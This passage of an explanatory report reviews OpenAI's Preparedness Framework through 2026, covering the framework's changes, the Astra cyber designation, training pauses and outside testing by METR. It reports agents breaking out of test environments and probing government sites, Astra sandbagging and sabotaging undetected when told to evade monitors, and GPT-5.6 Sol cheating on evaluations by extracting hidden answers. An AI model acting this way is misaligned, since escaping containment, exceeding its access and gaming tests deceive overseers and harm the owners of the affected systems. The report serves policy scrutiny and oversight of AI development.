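Footnote 6 covers models that OpenAI itself makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling an existing one. Distilling means training a model, usually a smaller one, on another's outputs. If the original was below High, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it is significantly more capable. OpenAI would have to do some testing to discover an unexpected increase.

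### The removal of persuasion

TechCrunch did not mention that OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* reported the removal and noted that the company's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. Goldman and Kahn made the removal their main subject. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and said it would rely on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Axios that the framework was for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

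Oren Etzioni, founder of an organisation that offers tools against manipulated media, called the decision a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. A safety researcher who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously found it reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon. Stein-Perlman also supported the removal, with some worry about deception. Those arguments are convincing for ordinary propaganda, which OpenAI can look for once a model is in use, but weaker for the extreme case in the 2023 rules, a model that can convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Mowshowitz pointed out that such a model could persuade people not to stop it, so the harm might not be as reversible as OpenAI's criteria assume. Several other developers moved in the opposite direction in 2025, adding sections on harmful manipulation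 to their frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

### Who applies the rules

The leadership of this work had also changed. The day before OpenAI published the revision, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, head of the Preparedness team since July 2024, announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a health-care team at the company three weeks earlier. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Candela had been closely involved in preparing the new framework, that several teams now shared the testing work, and that the SAG, under Agarwal, now handled all governance. The framework provides for one-year terms and a rotating chair, so a change at the top of the SAG is not in itself a warning sign, but it does not name the group's members.

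Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined what the framework requires. They classified its provisions by strength, from allowing an action to requiring it, and compared its coverage with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk. They found that OpenAI gave low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24, encouraged the release of models with "medium" capabilities and let its chief executive override safety recommendations. They concluded that the framework did not guarantee any safety practice.

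Part of that conclusion follows from the definitions Coggins and colleagues use. They count something as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and almost no voluntary policy could meet that standard. OpenAI had also allowed the release of medium-risk models since 2023, and it tests for some other harms outside the framework. The paper wrongly states that Sam Altman, the chief executive, co-led the board's safety committee. OpenAI had announced in September 2024 that he was no longer a member. The paper's finding about the chief executive's power is correct and also applies to the clause about rivals. Unless the board steps in, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether OpenAI has met the conditions for weakening its safeguards.

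## What happened to the rules and the testing by December 2026

OpenAI promised in April 2025 to publicly acknowledge any use of the marginal-risk clause. No such acknowledgement was known as of early December 2026.

The company also promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. Outsiders have no way to check whether one took place, and OpenAI had not promised to publish the result. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it did not issue a new version. A review can end without changes, so the lack of a new version does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

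### A second framework for regulators

The May statement introduced a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework remains in force as OpenAI's own policy.

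Several practices that were optional for OpenAI are now legal duties or commitments under the code. The company must publish a risk assessment report for each model the rules cover, report serious safety incidents to the authorities, and reassess the new framework at least every 12 months. It must also publish any material changes to the framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. In April 2025, OpenAI could decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and needed no report. The new rules define which models are covered, based partly on the computing power used to train them.

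The duty to explain changes would also have helped with Steven Adler's complaint that OpenAI had quietly dropped its promise to test fine-tuned models. But the duty applies only to the new framework, and OpenAI can still revise the Preparedness Framework as it chooses.

The new document covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework. Under the new document, a risk is severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The document also brings back a version of the persuasion risk, which OpenAI had removed in 2025, under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI set no capability levels for this risk, called its approach exploratory and argued that monitoring after release would often work better than testing before it. It gave a similar argument for removing persuasion.

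The document contains nothing like the marginal-risk clause. If the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI may not deploy the model until it has added protections, whatever a rival has done. OpenAI still decides what level is acceptable, and it lists market analyses among its sources for assessing risk, so competitors' products could influence the decision. But a company that relaxed its safeguards under the clause would also have to justify the remaining risk under the regulators' framework.

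The document is weaker on testing. OpenAI commits to automated tests before deployment but sets no minimum number of days for them, and it says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views.

### Astra and the Critical level

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Soon afterwards a different model, Astra, became the first to test OpenAI's rules for Critical capability. The main events were these:

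| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security standards |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
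| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 25–26 September | Paused training of its latest models again |

OpenAI gave its first warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), within a day of reaching that conclusion. The evidence became stronger over the next three weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The company was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. When experts tried Astra on well-defended software, it also found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

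Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August it paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security requirements. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some training and testing of Astra already met those requirements, while a significant amount of other work was still on hold.

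The two-week pause is not clear evidence that OpenAI followed the rule either. On 18 August, the company said it was slowing down because of both the July break-in and the early findings about Astra. In its September account, it described the pause as a response to the break-in and said it had paused certain training runs while it made its systems more secure.

OpenAI can still argue that it followed the rule as written. The rule requires a halt only until the company has *specified* safeguards, and by the time OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical, it had specified them and put many in place. But this also shows how little the rule requires, since a developer with a plan ready when it discovers a Critical capability does not have to stop at all, and OpenAI itself judges whether the plan is adequate.

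OpenAI did slow Astra's release. It estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* doubted that the slowdown would survive commercial pressure. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first warning, which is consistent with commercial pressure but also with OpenAI's explanation that the safeguards were ready.

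### The case for releasing Astra

To release Astra, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections were meant to catch what the model did not refuse. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the limits would block some legitimate security work.

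OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards made it safe enough, which is a stronger claim than saying it added little to existing danger. The company did not cite any rival's model, although the marginal-risk clause covers Critical capability and competitors were releasing strong models.

One of those safeguards is software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

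In 2025, OpenAI had also planned to revise the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. Astra reached that level before the revision, and OpenAI had to apply rules it had already announced it would change.

About three weeks later, OpenAI stopped training again, just after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* linked the pause to a separate incident on 20 September, in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment.

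Both pauses in training followed incidents. The framework calls for a halt based on a model's capabilities, so it gives OpenAI little guidance on when to stop over misbehavior by a less capable model.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI acknowledged on 18 August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It planned to combine monitoring, security and alignment (making models behave as intended) in rules covering training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* called this a rewrite and said most of the framework dated from 2023. That is roughly true of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but OpenAI introduced the two-level system and the clause about rivals only in April 2025.

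One weakness of the existing approach was that OpenAI decided how closely to monitor a model based on how dangerous it expected the model to be. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that nobody had been monitoring the model involved in the July break-in because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the decision no longer depends on a separate forecast for each one.

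No new version of the framework was publicly known by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement, and the safety news dated 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page includes no replacement. OpenAI did publish material that a new version might contain. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, it argued that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it, and wrote that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, outlined OpenAI's precautions during research, internal use and public release.

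This is a significant change of emphasis from April 2025, when TechCrunch and others mainly asked how long OpenAI tested a finished model. Testing before release cannot prevent harm that a model does during training.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. Other outlets relayed the newspaper's account, as they had with its April 2025 story on testing time. Constantin (2026) wrote in The Next Web's article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, that no single team now had the whole picture.

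The next day, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

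The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for separate risks, but disagree about whether those people still form a Preparedness team. OpenAI had already told reporters in April 2025 that several teams shared the testing work, so the change may be smaller than the word "disbanded" suggests. Officially, the Safety Advisory Group still brings the evidence on all the risks together. But it depends on others to run the tests, and dividing that work makes it easier to miss a danger that no single team clearly covers.

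### Outside testing in 2026

Some of the previous year's complaints did not apply to METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had access to the final version of the model, whereas it had tested earlier checkpoints of o3. It also had a version it called "railfree", apparently one without the usual restrictions, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI answered questions about its internal practices and told METR about incidents inside the company.

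METR did not state how long it had for testing, so there is no figure to compare with the 15 days or three weeks for o3. No figure had become public for Astra either. The public evidence does not show whether testing time grew or shrank after April 2025.

More time might not have solved METR's main problem, which was that the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden code that showed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

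| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model had not reached the Critical level in AI self-improvement, based partly on the general trend in AI progress and partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared. The outside evaluator therefore relied partly on the developer's results to make up for the weakness of its own. Harder tasks that are difficult to cheat on would help more than extra days of testing with the existing tasks.

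METR also disclosed limits on its independence. As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its report. METR understood that OpenAI was checking only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions at the company's request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public material, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

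METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. Three months later, OpenAI reported almost exactly that pattern with Astra. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Astra was also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

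OpenAI attributes the improvement to better training. That may be right, but pre-release tests cannot show whether it is. METR wrote that checking whether models had merely learned to evade monitoring would need "deep access to internal systems".

OpenAI moved towards providing such access in the autumn. On 22 September it published priorities and principles for outside assessors, summarised in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted assessors to examine its safety cases (structured arguments that the risks of an activity are under control), check whether staff followed the conditions in them, and try to defeat its safeguards. Developers could ask for redactions and would have time to fix problems before assessors published their findings. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but the same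 terms could keep embarrassing findings from the public.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that OpenAI began in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It includes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees and a procedure for disputes. If assessors can work inside the company while it develops a model, the number of days they get just before release will matter less, but they will still need enough time to reach conclusions and the freedom to publish them.

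### The proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading developers adopt common limits. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary published the next day, quotes their two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. "Superintelligence" here means AI far more capable than people.

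OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a model that always narrowed the next word to four equally likely options would score four. Perplexity is convenient because developers can calculate it for very different models. But it does not directly measure dangerous skills, and two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in hacking ability if one was trained more for it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company also wants to use other tests, and that a score could show when a model needs closer scrutiny but not whether its safeguards are good enough.

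The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Since OpenAI had found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, a strict threshold might restrict the company's own models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that the proposal does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Downes, who writes mainly about online learning, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for a first proposal, but it fairly describes the effect until somebody fills in those gaps.

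OpenAI's reasoning about competition is close to that behind the 2025 clause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They also argue that a cautious developer can fall behind. Constantin quotes them as saying that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI had already asked on 9 September for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

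The clause allows a rival's carelessness to justify weaker safeguards at OpenAI, while the proposal would have developers agree on safeguards first and loosen the limits only as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The proposal is closer to Anthropic's position that it will follow its stricter recommendations when other developers do the same. It would also better address the race that critics of the clause feared, provided that developers join and someone can verify what they do.

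Even with an agreement in place, a developer could refuse to sign or break the rules later. The proposal does not set out what the others should do then. The marginal-risk clause, which was written for that situation, does, and OpenAI has not announced that it will drop the clause.
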